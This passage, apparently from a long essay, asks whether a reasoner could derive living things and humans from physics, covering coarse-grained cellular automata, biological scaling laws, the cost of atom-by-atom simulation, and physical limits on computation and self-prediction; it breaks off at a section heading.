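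Under rule 128, a run of $n$ black blocks shrinks by one block at each end per step, so we can calculate its length after $t$ steps, $n - 2t$, without running either rule. But rule 128 leaves out nearly everything that makes rule 146 complicated. In a random starting row, a block is still black after six steps of rule 146 only if 15 particular cells all started black, which has a probability of 1 in 32,768. After that, rule 128 almost always predicts white blocks, while the pattern of cells inside them keeps changing.

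Other simplified rules keep more of what we might care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. By grouping cells into blocks of two, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simplified rule with three colours, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

They found simpler descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 they failed on were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. Rule 154 produces a fairly regular pattern, so failure was not limited to rules that look random. They suspected that they failed only because they lacked the computing power to search larger blocks.

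The search is hard because there are $2^{2^N}$ ways to assign black or white to every possible block of $N$ cells, which is 65,536 for $N = 4$ but about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ for $N = 7$. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that rules out many of these assignments at once, and searched all block sizes up to seven on a laptop. They still found none for the 16 rules, though they looked only for new rules with two colours. They know of no general way to prove that none exists.

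Rule 110, which can run any computer program, was one of the successes. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld explain that it never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. They replaced each block of five cells with a black cell if it was 01010 and a white cell otherwise. Under the new rule, every cell is white after one step and stays white. This correctly predicts that 01010 will not appear after the starting row, but it predicts nothing else, so it would not help anyone find out what the computer is calculating.

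Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this description trivial. They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists usually want only coarse information. That is reasonable if a coarse description keeps the information they want, but a description can be valid without keeping it. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, use mutual information to study which coarse-grainings pick out emergent structures.

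### Finding the right description

Even when a useful description exists, it may be hard to find without seeing the thing it describes. In 1977 the physicist Victor Weisskopf imagined theorists who had lived indoors from birth and never seen any natural structures. He guessed that they would predict atoms, molecules, crystals and gases, but "most likely not the existence of liquids" (quoted in Evans, Frenkel and Dijkstra, 2019, *From simple liquids to colloids and soft matter*).

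Whether matter has a liquid state, as disordered as a gas but almost as dense as a solid, depends on the forces between its particles. Evans and colleagues describe mixtures of small solid particles and polymers in which researchers can adjust the range of the attraction. If the range is too short, there is no stable liquid, only a gas-like fluid and a crystal.

If Weisskopf's theorists had a computer and simulated a few thousand argon atoms at different temperatures and densities, they would see a liquid appear without having thought of one beforehand. In 1957, Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright used simulations to show that hard spheres can freeze into a crystal even though they do not attract each other. Many physicists had doubted this was possible. In later experiments, tiny plastic spheres crystallized at the predicted density.

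A reasoner could simulate a small system in full detail, look for patterns, and use them to predict larger systems. This works only if the patterns appear in a system small enough to simulate. A few thousand atoms are enough to show how a liquid behaves, but they are too few to make up a cell.

Superconductivity, Anderson's example of a slow discovery, was harder to explain than liquids. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in 1911, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did not explain it until 1957. They realised that vibrations of the surrounding atoms can cause electrons, which normally repel each other, to form pairs. Many excellent physicists had failed to find this description even though they knew what they had to explain. A more intelligent reasoner might have found it much sooner, but it would first have needed a reason to look for it.

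### Do living things have simple descriptions?

Natural selection is the best candidate for a coarse description of life, because it does not depend on what organisms are made of. Breeders can even predict how much a trait will change in one generation with a short formula:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is the difference between the trait's average among the animals that breed and its average in the whole population, $h^2$ is the trait's heritability, and $R$ is the change in the average in the next generation. If the birds that survive a drought and breed have beaks 0.5 mm deeper than average, and the heritability is 0.8, we can predict without any information about DNA that the next generation's beaks will be about 0.4 mm deeper.

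But breeders have to measure the heritability, which changes as the population evolves. The formula also covers only traits that already vary, so it can't predict which new traits will appear. New traits often depend on single mutations. In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation giving its carriers 1% more offspring has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Usually it disappears by chance while only a few individuals have it.

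In *What Is Life?* (1944), Schrödinger explained why averaging might fail for living things. Most physical laws, he wrote, are accurate because they describe enormous numbers of atoms, but a gene has a predictable effect on the whole organism despite having far too few atoms for their random fluctuations to average out. For example, changing one letter in one copy of the gene *FGFR3* causes achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism. The mutation changes only a handful of the more than $10^{16}$ atoms in a fertilised human egg, so a description of only the egg's temperature, pressure and average chemical composition would miss it.

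Biologists avoid this problem by keeping the sequence of letters in DNA and ignoring the exact positions of its atoms. This is still coarse-graining, but it keeps the details that the cell copies and uses. A reasoner that started from physics would have to discover which details to keep.

Parts of the nervous system also have good coarse descriptions. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how a nerve signal travels, using only four variables for each patch of a nerve cell's membrane instead of the positions of all its molecules. They fitted their equations to experiments on squid. Everyday psychology is coarser still. If we know that someone is thirsty and believes there is water in the fridge, we can often predict where they will go without knowing anything about their neurons.

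### Measuring emergence

Some researchers have tried to define mathematically when a large-scale description is better than a detailed one. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a measure called effective information. It is the number of bits that a system's present state provides about its next state if every present state is equally likely. They use the term causal emergence for cases where a coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one.

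Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random. From the eighth, it stays where it is. Its effective information is

$$\log_2 8 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

If we group the first seven states into one, two states remain, and each always leads to itself, so the effective information rises to 1 bit.

Critics, including Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee in 2022, object to how the measure assigns probabilities. In this example, the group of seven has a probability of 7/8 in the detailed description but only 1/2 in the coarse one. If we keep it at 7/8, the coarse description also has 0.54 bits and the gain disappears. This seems a serious problem for the claim that the larger scale has extra causal power. The coarse description is still more convenient, because it leaves out random changes that don't affect which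 group the system is in.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a different test in *Software in the Natural World* (2024). They compare large-scale processes to software, which people can understand without knowing about the currents in a computer's chips. In its simplest form, their condition is that if $X$ is the detailed state and $Z$ the coarse one,

$$\Pr(Z_{\text{later}} \mid Z_{\text{now}}, X_{\text{now}}) = \Pr(Z_{\text{later}} \mid Z_{\text{now}})$$

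In other words, someone who knows the coarse state could not forecast it any better by learning the details. The blocks in rule 146 meet this condition exactly, but so does the nearly empty description of rule 110, which means the condition does not show whether a description is useful. It also doesn't provide a quick way to find one.

Living things could satisfy the condition only approximately. Engineers design computers so that a fault in one transistor rarely changes what a program does. Cells similarly repair most DNA damage, but some mutations remain, and evolution would run out of new variation without them.

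## Which features would any organism have, whatever its history?

Some facts about organisms follow from physics in a few lines of arithmetic, without simulation. They hold whichever mutations occurred, so a reasoner can derive them without knowing about frozen accidents.

### Diffusion, weight and swimming

Molecules in still water move by random collisions, which push them backwards as often as forwards. The time a molecule typically takes to travel a distance $x$ therefore grows as the square of the distance:

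$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{2D}$$

For oxygen in water, $D$ is about 0.0024 mm² per second.

| Distance | Typical time for oxygen to diffuse |
|---|---|
| 0.01 mm (a small animal cell) | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 mm | 3.5 minutes |
| 1 cm | 6 hours |
| 1 m | 7 years |

Diffusion can supply a single cell with oxygen, but not a whole person. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an oxygen molecule in typical living tissue diffuses only about 0.25 mm in the 29 or so seconds before the tissue uses it up. A much thicker organism needs a faster way to move oxygen, but physics does not determine which. Mammals pump blood and insects let air in through branching tubes, while flatworms are thin enough to rely on diffusion. The 29-second estimate also depends on measurements of real organisms. Tissue that used oxygen 100 times more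 slowly could be ten times as thick.

Weight sets another limit. In his 1926 essay *On Being the Right Size*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a giant ten times as tall as a man, with the same proportions. The giant would weigh 1,000 times as much, but the cross-section of his bones would be only 100 times as large, so each square centimetre of bone would carry ten times the load. Haldane concluded that the giant would break his thighs with every step. Large land animals therefore need relatively thick legs. They also fall faster, because weight increases more with size than air resistance does. A mouse can survive a fall down a deep mine shaft that would kill a rat, a man or a horse.

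Very small swimmers have a different problem. The Reynolds number compares a swimmer's inertia with the drag from the water's viscosity:

$$\mathrm{Re} = \frac{\rho v L}{\mu}$$

The Reynolds number of a swimmer is $\rho vL/\mu$, where $\rho$ and $\mu$ are the water's density and viscosity, and $v$ and $L$ are the swimmer's speed and length. It is about a million for a person and less than one ten-thousandth for a bacterium. In a 1977 lecture, the physicist Edward Purcell calculated that a bacterium that stopped swimming would coast for a tenth of the width of an atom. At this scale, a stroke followed by the same stroke in reverse returns the swimmer to where it started, whatever the speed of each stroke, so a microscopic scallop could not swim by opening and closing its shell. Microbes need a motion that looks different when played backwards, such as the turning of a corkscrew, which is how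 *E. coli* swims.

### How tall can a land animal be?

In 1980 the physicist William Press tried to calculate the size of a human being from fundamental constants, such as the mass and charge of the electron. Page (2007), in *The Height of a Giraffe*, explains how Press used three assumptions about people:

1. We are made of complicated molecules. The temperature must be low enough for these to survive but high enough for them to react.
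2. We breathe an atmosphere that is not hydrogen and helium. Our planet's gravity must be too weak to hold those gases but strong enough to hold heavier ones.
3. We are as large as we can be without breaking when we fall over.

The first two assumptions work well. In Page's simplified version, they imply a planet with 1.4 times the Earth's radius and 0.69 times its surface gravity.

To find the height $L$ of the animal, suppose its atoms have width $a$ and mass $m$. It has $(L/a)^3$ of them, so falling over releases an energy of about $(L/a)^3\,mgL$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Snapping it in two means breaking bonds of energy $E$ across a layer of $(L/a)^2$ atoms. If the two energies are equal,

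$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac{Ea}{mg}}$$

Press estimated human size at 2.6 cm, nearly 100 times too small. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler thought his estimate was more realistic for pond-skaters. Press realised that he had treated people as brittle. Our bodies consist largely of long molecules, which spread the energy of a fall through a large volume instead of a single layer.

Page replaced the third assumption. He looked for the tallest animal that can run without overheating. Running takes a power of about $\rho g^{3/2}h^{7/2}$ for an animal of height $h$ and density $\rho$. If heat escapes by conduction, the animal can lose about $\kappa T h$, where $\kappa$ is its thermal conductivity and $T$ the temperature. Setting these equal gives

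$$h \approx \left(\frac{\kappa T}{\rho g^{3/2}}\right)^{2/5}$$

With $\kappa$, $T$, $\rho$ and $g$ estimated from fundamental constants, this comes to 2.4 m. Page then dropped a factor of 0.69, partly because the result, 3.6 m, was closer to a giraffe's height. The tallest giraffe on record was 5.88 m, according to *Anthropic Estimates for Many Parameters of Physics and Astronomy* (2017). The masses corresponding to Page's two estimates are 14 and 42 times that of the heaviest elephant.

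Much of the agreement on height is luck. Page ignored many numerical factors, so his formula uses a temperature of about 7,400 K and a conductivity hundreds of times that of flesh. Realistic values for all four quantities give a height of about 12 cm. Real animals can be taller because their blood carries heat to the skin and they sweat or pant.

The biological assumption also affects the calculated height more than the constants do. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed a limit based on the speeds of processes such as pumping blood, and by Page's calculation it allows animals 3.2 km tall. So three plausible assumptions about animals, combined with the same physics, give 2.6 cm, 2.4 m and 3.2 km. Someone who had never seen an animal would have little reason to choose 2.4 m. Even Press did not expect this kind of argument to distinguish people from elephants.

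### Metabolic rate and body size

In 1838 Pierre Sarrus and Jean-François Rameaux argued that a warm-blooded animal must produce heat as fast as it loses heat through its skin. Surface area grows as the 2/3 power of volume, so metabolic rate $B$ should grow as the 2/3 power of body mass $M$. But in 1932 Max Kleiber compared 13 measurements from animals ranging from a dove to a steer, and an exponent of 0.74 fit best. He later rounded it to 3/4, partly because that was easier to calculate on a slide rule. An elephant 200,000 times as heavy as a mouse would use about 9,500 times as much energy with an exponent of 3/4, but only about 3,400 times as much with 2/3.

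Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist offered an explanation in *A general model for the origin of allometric scaling laws in biology* (1997). They derived the exponent from the network of blood vessels. Suppose each vessel splits into $n$ smaller ones, and this happens $N$ times between the aorta and the capillaries. West and Brown (2005) give a short version of the argument:

1. Capillaries are the same in all mammals, so metabolic rate is proportional to their number: $B \propto n^N$.
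2. The network has to reach every part of the body, which makes each vessel $n^{1/3}$ times as long as its branches.
3. Natural selection has minimized the energy that the heart uses. In large vessels, this means that the branches have the same total cross-section as the vessel they come from. Otherwise part of each pulse would bounce back.

Each level of the network therefore holds $n^{1/3}$ times as much blood as the level below it, and most of the blood is in the largest vessels. The total volume is proportional to $n^N \times n^{N/3}$, or $B^{4/3}$. Since blood volume is proportional to body mass,

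$$M \propto B^{4/3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \propto M^{3/4}$$

Other premises lead to the same exponent. In 1973 Thomas McMahon derived 3/4 by assuming that limbs are just thick enough not to buckle and that metabolic rate is proportional to muscle power. Deriving the right exponent is therefore weak evidence for either theory.

The network theory also fits small mammals poorly. Friction matters more in narrow vessels, which changes how they should branch. Including this effect changes the formula to $M = c_1B^{4/3} + c_2B$. The last term matters more for small animals, so the exponent should move towards 1. The measured exponent falls instead, as Ilker and colleagues point out. West and Brown had claimed that their theory predicts the fall, but this formula implies a rise.

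The exponent may not be 3/4. In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, Dodds, Rothman and Weitz found 0.668 for 357 mammal species lighter than 10 kg and 0.666 for 398 bird species. In *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, Glazier (2022) counted 358 studies that found significant variation in the exponent and 22 that supported a universal 3/4. Reported values run from about 0.1 to 1.6, though most are between 0.5 and 1. Counting studies is a crude way to settle the question, but some of the variation is clearly systematic. For example, small crustaceans called amphipods have different exponents in springs with and without predatory fish.

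A looser pattern holds more widely, from bacteria to whales. Most organisms use about 4 watts per kilogram at rest, and 86% of those in Ilker and colleagues' data are within a factor of ten of this. Ilker and colleagues also calculated theoretical limits from the chemistry of ATP, which powers cells. All the organisms fall between these limits, but the upper limit is more than 20 billion times the lower.

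### Heredity and the cost of information

In *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger also worked out what genes must be like, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He started from two observations. Experiments with X-rays suggested that a gene contains only about a thousand atoms, yet families pass on some traits unchanged for centuries. Heat constantly jostles those atoms, so something must hold them in place. If rearranging them takes an energy $W$, the arrangement typically lasts for

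$$t \approx \tau e^{W/kT}$$

where $\tau$ is roughly the time of one atomic vibration. With $\tau = 10^{-14}$ seconds, an arrangement lasts a tenth of a second if $W$ is $30\,kT$, but 36,000 years if it is $60\,kT$. Schrödinger concluded that genes must be held together by chemical bonds, as molecules and crystals are.

An ordinary crystal repeats the same pattern, so it can store very little information. Schrödinger therefore proposed that the carrier of heredity is an "aperiodic crystal", a stable structure whose parts vary along its length like the dots and dashes of Morse code. DNA fits this description well. But the argument was not enough to identify the molecule, and he repeated leading geneticists' view that genes were probably proteins.

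Any organism that keeps overwriting its memory also needs a supply of energy and somewhere to put the waste heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit at temperature $T$ releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature.

Organisms usually use far more energy than this limit. Choosing one of 20 amino acids takes $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, so the limit for adding one to a protein is about $1.3\times10^{-20}$ joules. Cells use the energy of about four ATP molecules to add one, roughly 25 to 35 times the limit. Brains are probably much further from the limit. If a human brain uses 20 watts and its synapses pass on $10^{15}$ signals a second, each signal uses about 7 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

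### Does physics narrow life to a few forms?

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks physics tightly restricts life at every scale. In *The laws of life* (2017), he argues that animals on other planets would probably have legs rather than wheels, because a wheel cannot climb an obstacle higher than its own radius. He also expects life elsewhere to be based on carbon and to get its energy by moving electrons between molecules, since nuclear reactions are much harder to harness.

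His evidence for carbon is strong because some of it comes from meteorites. They contain amino acids, sugars and some of the building blocks of DNA, while nearly all their silicon is in minerals and glasses. The variety of carbon compounds therefore can't be an accident of evolution on Earth.

Features that all life on Earth shares are weaker evidence, because every known organism has a common ancestor. Cockell suggests that physics and chemistry favored the 20 standard amino acids and the small number of ways in which proteins fold. He acknowledges that early life may instead have happened to settle on a few folds that worked. Wings are better evidence because insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved them separately. The case against wheels is less convincing as a general rule, since bacteria have rotating flagella. It may apply only to large animals, which would also have to evolve blood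 vessels and muscles that could rotate.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held nearly the opposite view, arguing in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if evolution started again from an early point, it would almost certainly not produce anything like us. As with Hartle's birds and carrier pigeons, much of this disagreement is about the level of detail. Glazier objects more directly to looking for universal laws like those of physics. In his view, physical constraints set the outer limits of metabolic scaling, while evolution and the environment determine where each species falls within them. Cockell himself says it is unclear how far physics narrows the possibilities, and that a proper test may require finding life that began independently.

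### Which of these were predictions?

An argument people construct after seeing the answer is less impressive than a prediction, because they can keep changing the assumptions until the argument gives that answer.

| Claim | Did it come before the observation? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic rate grows as $M^{2/3}$ (Sarrus and Rameaux) | Yes | Close for birds and small mammals, but not for many other groups |
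| Genes are stable, irregular molecules (Schrödinger) | Yes, though he already knew how stable genes are | Correct |
| Erasing a bit releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat (Landauer) | Yes | Experiments supported it in 2012 |
| Tiny swimmers need a motion that differs in reverse (Purcell) | No, biologists had already seen how bacteria swim | Correct at very low Reynolds numbers |
| Metabolic rate grows as $M^{3/4}$ (West, Brown and Enquist) | No | Disputed |
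| People are a few centimetres tall (Press) | No | Nearly 100 times too small |
| The tallest runners are 2.4 to 3.6 m tall (Page) | No | Right to within a factor of about 2.5 |

Schrödinger and Landauer succeeded with claims that weren't about any particular animal. Press and Page tried to calculate the size of animals they had already seen, and even then they needed some luck to get close.

### What physics leaves open about humans

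Every animal that has ever lived satisfied these constraints, and so would many animals that never evolved. A large land animal needs strong legs, but physics does not require two of them. We have four limbs because our ancestors were fish with two pairs of fins, while insects walk on six legs and spiders on eight.

Physics does not determine which kind of eyes animals on a sunlit planet would have. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, most other mammals have two, and many birds have four, yet all of them see well enough to survive under the same sun.

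Physics constrains language even less. People speak or sign thousands of languages, and Landauer's limit is the same for all of them. The physics of sound affects which noises a mouth can make and how far they carry, but deaf communities have created full languages without sound.

Physics also sets a minimum for how much food a society needs. Paris had roughly 600,000 people in 1795. At about 80 watts each, they needed food that supplied at least 48 megawatts, and they would have needed as much if France had still been a monarchy.

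## Could any computer inside the universe run the whole calculation?

Where general constraints don't settle something, a reasoner could still try to simulate it atom by atom. A human body has about $7\times10^{27}$ atoms. At the usual one femtosecond per step, one second of a person's life takes $10^{15}$ steps:

$$7\times10^{27} \times 10^{15} = 7\times10^{42} \text{ atom updates}$$

LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), performs about $2.2\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second. Suppose each atom update takes 1,000 operations, which is low even for a classical force field, a model that leaves out the electrons. LineShine would then need about $10^{20}$ years to simulate one second of the person's life.

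The table applies the same assumptions to other links in the chain. The figure for living things assumes they had their present mass, roughly two trillion tonnes, for the whole four billion years, which is probably too much for most of that time.

| System | Atoms | Simulated time | Atom updates | Time on LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimal bacterium | $3\times10^{9}$ | 105 minutes | $2\times10^{28}$ | 300,000 years |
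| A human body | $7\times10^{27}$ | 1 second | $7\times10^{42}$ | $10^{20}$ years |
| A glass of water (200 ml) | $2\times10^{25}$ | 1 week | $10^{46}$ | $2\times10^{23}$ years |
| All living things | $2\times10^{41}$ | 4 billion years | $3\times10^{73}$ | $4\times10^{50}$ years |
| All living things and the oceans | $1.4\times10^{47}$ | 4 billion years | $2\times10^{79}$ | $3\times10^{56}$ years |

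### Chemistry on the early Earth

The glass of water is about the amount Stanley Miller used in 1952, when he ran sparks through a mixture of simple gases and water vapour for a week and found amino acids. *Discovering chemistry with an ab initio nanoreactor*, by Lee-Ping Wang and colleagues (2014), describes a computer version of this experiment that calculates the forces from quantum mechanics. According to Folding@home's *A discussion of recent FAH work on ab initio nanoreactor*, the simulations started with 50 to 100 molecules. A virtual piston repeatedly pushed the molecules together, because otherwise they would have reacted too rarely. The early-Earth mixture produced more than 700 different reactions and molecules of up to 16 atoms, including the amino acid glycine. A similar simulation of acetylene covered about half a billionth of a second.

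In *Exploring the frontiers of condensed-phase chemistry*, Zhang, Makoś and colleagues (2024) replaced the quantum calculations with a machine-learned potential. Their simulations also formed glycine. In another test they followed 1,000 atoms for 10 nanoseconds, whereas Miller's experiment ran for a week, which is 60 trillion times as long.

A program can avoid most of this waiting by searching for reactions directly. *ReactionAtlas* (Gugler, Eissler and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to propose transition states, the arrangements of atoms at the top of the energy barrier between one set of molecules and another. Starting from eight simple substances, including formaldehyde, water and carbon dioxide, the program found about 47,000 reactions among 12,000 compounds. Each reaction took about 23 minutes on a machine with a modest graphics processor, for a total of roughly two years of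 machine time. The results included the formose cycle, a set of reactions that turns formaldehyde into sugars and may have supplied them to the early Earth.

This is a large saving, but it shrinks as molecules grow. As a rough test of coverage, Gugler and colleagues checked how many compounds with their own Wikipedia articles the program had found. It had found 83% of those with four carbon atoms but only 16% of those with five, because the team had limited the computation. Ribose, the sugar in RNA, has five carbon atoms. The calculations also describe a gas without catalysts, whereas the real formose reaction runs in alkaline water, usually with calcium. Nobody has simulated the whole route from such a mixture to a molecule that copies itself.

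### A minimal cell

The bacterium in the table is JCVI-syn3A, which researchers made by removing genes from a natural species until 493 remained. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated its complete life cycle, including division. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that simulating a 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors. The simulated cycle's average length was within two minutes of the real one's.

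The run takes six days rather than 300,000 years because the model has no atoms. It treats whole molecules as units that move around and react at set rates, most of which came from experiments. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version. It had more than 7,200 reactions, and biochemists had measured most of its reaction rates in related organisms. The team estimated the starting amounts of small molecules from *E. coli* and took the positions of 503 ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, from electron-microscope images of a frozen cell. The function of 87 of the 452 protein-coding genes was still unclear.

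The 2026 model also used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth, and the team repeatedly checked it against experiments. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence that biologists understand this cell, but weak evidence that anyone could derive it from physics. A reasoner might calculate the reaction rates one by one from quantum mechanics, but it would first need the genome.

Other researchers are working closer to the atomic scale. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, showed how to assemble a model of all of JCVI-syn3A from beads that each stand for a few atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a later model of this kind, built at half the cell's diameter to save computation. That model also took the cell's composition from measurements.

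### Brains

Brain models leave out even more. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections and building the computer model. Co-author Philip Shiu led a 2024 study that simulated a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, on a laptop. The simulation took its wiring from electron-microscope images of a real fly's brain and used the same simple equation for every neuron.

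In 2025 a team from Japan and the United States simulated 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, about as many as in a mouse's cortex, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Each simulated second took about half a minute. The team generated the wiring from data on many mice rather than copying one scanned brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons. If the computing time grew only with the number of neurons, LineShine, which is about five times as fast as Fugaku, would need most of a day to simulate one second of a human brain.

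So simulating a human brain at this level of detail may soon be feasible, but nobody has a complete map of one. The laws of physics don't contain the map either. To derive it from those laws, a reasoner would have to simulate an embryo growing into an adult, along with everything the person saw and heard while growing up.

### The fastest possible computer

LineShine is nowhere near the limits that physics sets. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics: a system with average energy $E$ needs at least a time $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change into a clearly different state, for example to flip a bit. A computer can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second, however it divides the energy among its parts. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, $E = mc^2$, the limit would be

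$$\frac{2mc^2}{\pi\hbar} \approx 5.4\times10^{50} \text{ operations per second}$$

on about $10^{31}$ bits of memory.

These are operations on single bits. If we allow 10,000 of them for each arithmetic operation, updating one atom takes $10^7$ bit operations. The one-kilogram computer could then simulate one second of a human body in about 0.13 seconds, and it would have enough memory for the position and velocity of every atom.

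In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd multiplies the maximum rate at which all the matter in the observable universe could perform operations by the universe's age, which gives about $10^{120}$ operations since the Big Bang. Simulating all living things and the oceans for four billion years with classical forces would take about $2\times10^{86}$ operations, so the number of operations does not rule out such a simulation of life on Earth. But Lloyd argues that even a quantum computer would need at least $10^{120}$ operations to simulate the entire universe, so no machine inside the universe could finish ahead of the universe itself.

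Lloyd stresses that nobody may ever reach his limits. A kilogram of matter computing at full speed would resemble a nuclear explosion. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand if the computer works in parallel, and by a billion if it performs one operation at a time. For a more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei, it gives a limit of about $10^{40}$ operations a second. At that rate per kilogram, a computer simulating all living things, but not the oceans, would need about three times the mass of the Moon to keep pace with them.

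Adding more computers would shorten the calculation only up to a point. The computers could divide the atoms among themselves, but they would have to run the time steps in order because each step starts from the result of the one before. Simulating four billion years in one-femtosecond steps would take about $1.3\times10^{32}$ steps. Even if each step took only as long as light takes to cross one atom, the calculation would take more than a million years. If evolution is computationally irreducible at this level of detail, no cleverer program could reduce that time much.

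### What happens if electrons are included

Classical force fields are often too inaccurate for chemical reactions, and most of them cannot break or form bonds. A machine-learned potential such as UMA-S-1.2 does better, but it needs perhaps 4 billion arithmetic operations per atom update, which makes every time in the table about 4 million times longer. The total for life and the oceans is then about $10^{93}$ operations on bits, still below $10^{120}$.

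An exact treatment of the electrons would be far more expensive. Seven water molecules have 70 electrons, 35 with each direction of spin. On a coarse grid of 1,000 points, their wavefunction contains

$$\binom{1000}{35}^2 \approx 3\times10^{129}$$

numbers, not counting repeats. An ordinary computer that wrote down each number once would exceed Lloyd's limit for the observable universe. A quantum computer would not have to write them down, and approximate methods rarely need more than a tiny fraction of them. Whether a simulation is possible even in principle therefore depends much more on how it treats electrons than on whether it covers a cell or a planet.

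### Counting only neurons

A reasoner could aim for some intelligent mind, rather than for human beings in particular, and skip the atoms entirely. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One of her estimates, the evolution anchor, assumes that this would take as much computation as evolution has performed since the first neurons, as Epoch AI explains. It multiplies that time by the rate at which all the nervous systems on Earth compute:

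$$10^{16} \text{ seconds} \times 10^{25} \text{ operations per second} = 10^{41} \text{ operations}$$

LineShine would need about 1.4 quadrillion years for this. That is impossibly long, but some $10^{35}$ times shorter than it would need to simulate the atoms of all living things.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the anchor leaves out the environment in which those animals evolved, which would also take computation to simulate. This seems right, since a nervous system that detects predators is an advantage only if the simulation includes predators and bodies for them to eat. A crude environment might be enough, but nobody knows how crude it could be. The anchor also starts with neurons, so it skips the origin of life and most of the history of single-celled organisms. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% in her overall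 forecast.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists other objections. Jennifer Lin objects that the anchor omits the search for a suitable brain architecture, which suggests the estimate is too low. Marius Hobbhahn objects that evolution is an inefficient method that engineers could improve on, which suggests it is too high.

It also discusses an upper bound that Ege Erdil based on sunlight. The Earth has received about $2\times10^{34}$ joules from the sun in four billion years. By Landauer's principle, that is enough to erase at most about $10^{55}$ bits at ordinary temperatures. The atom-by-atom simulation needs far more operations than this, mostly to track molecular motion that has no lasting effect. A simulation of evolution that needs far fewer operations might therefore exist, but the bound doesn't show how to write it.

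### A demon that has to predict itself

Laplace imagined his demon looking at the universe from outside. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no machine inside the universe could predict all its own future states, even if Newton's laws were exactly true. To predict its own behavior, the machine has to account for the calculation it is performing, which adds to that calculation.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) turned this kind of argument into theorems that hold whatever the laws of physics are. As a simple example, suppose that at noon we ask a machine, "At one o'clock, will your screen show the word *no*?" and give it until then to display *yes* or *no*. If the screen shows *yes*, the machine is wrong because the screen isn't showing *no*. Answering *no* is also wrong, because the screen then does show *no*, so more speed, memory or data would not help.

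A second machine could watch the first and answer correctly. But *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) points out that we can treat the two machines as one larger machine, which also gets at least one question wrong.

The theorems show that every predictor fails on some question, but it could still succeed on most. A computer that simulates the Earth before humans evolved doesn't have to include itself, so Wolpert's result is hardly an obstacle to deriving humans. The result matters more for a predictor that tells living people what they are about to do, because they may then do something else.

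### One history out of many

To simulate evolution, a reasoner that knew only the laws of physics would have to choose a plausible early Earth as its starting point and use random numbers for the outcomes of quantum events. A completed simulation would produce one history that could have happened, and a run with different random numbers would produce different organisms.

This already happens in simulations of a single cell. Thornburg and colleagues ran their 2022 model of JCVI-syn3A 207 times. The cell stayed healthy in 174 runs, and in the other 33 it ran out of a molecule it needs for taking in sugar.

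With enough runs, a reasoner could estimate how often evolution produces eyes, or animals that use language. This multiplies the computation by the number of runs. If language appeared in one run in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Repeating the simulation until it happened to match our own history would be hopeless. The mutations that separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees take about 180 million bits to specify, so getting them all by chance would require about $2^{180{,}000{,}000}$ runs, far more than Lloyd's limit of about $2^{399}$ operations for the observable universe.

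## Could a superintelligence find a shortcut?

No computer we know how to build could simulate the history of life atom by atom. A superintelligence (a reasoner far more capable than any human, but still limited by physics) might find a quicker method that nobody has thought of.

Arguments about whether a superintelligence could find a shortcut often confuse inferring laws from observations, as Newton did with gravity, with deriving consequences from known laws, as Clairaut did when he predicted the return of Halley's comet. Deriving human beings from physics is a task of the second kind, and a reasoner who is superb at inferring laws could still be unable to do it.

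### That Alien Message

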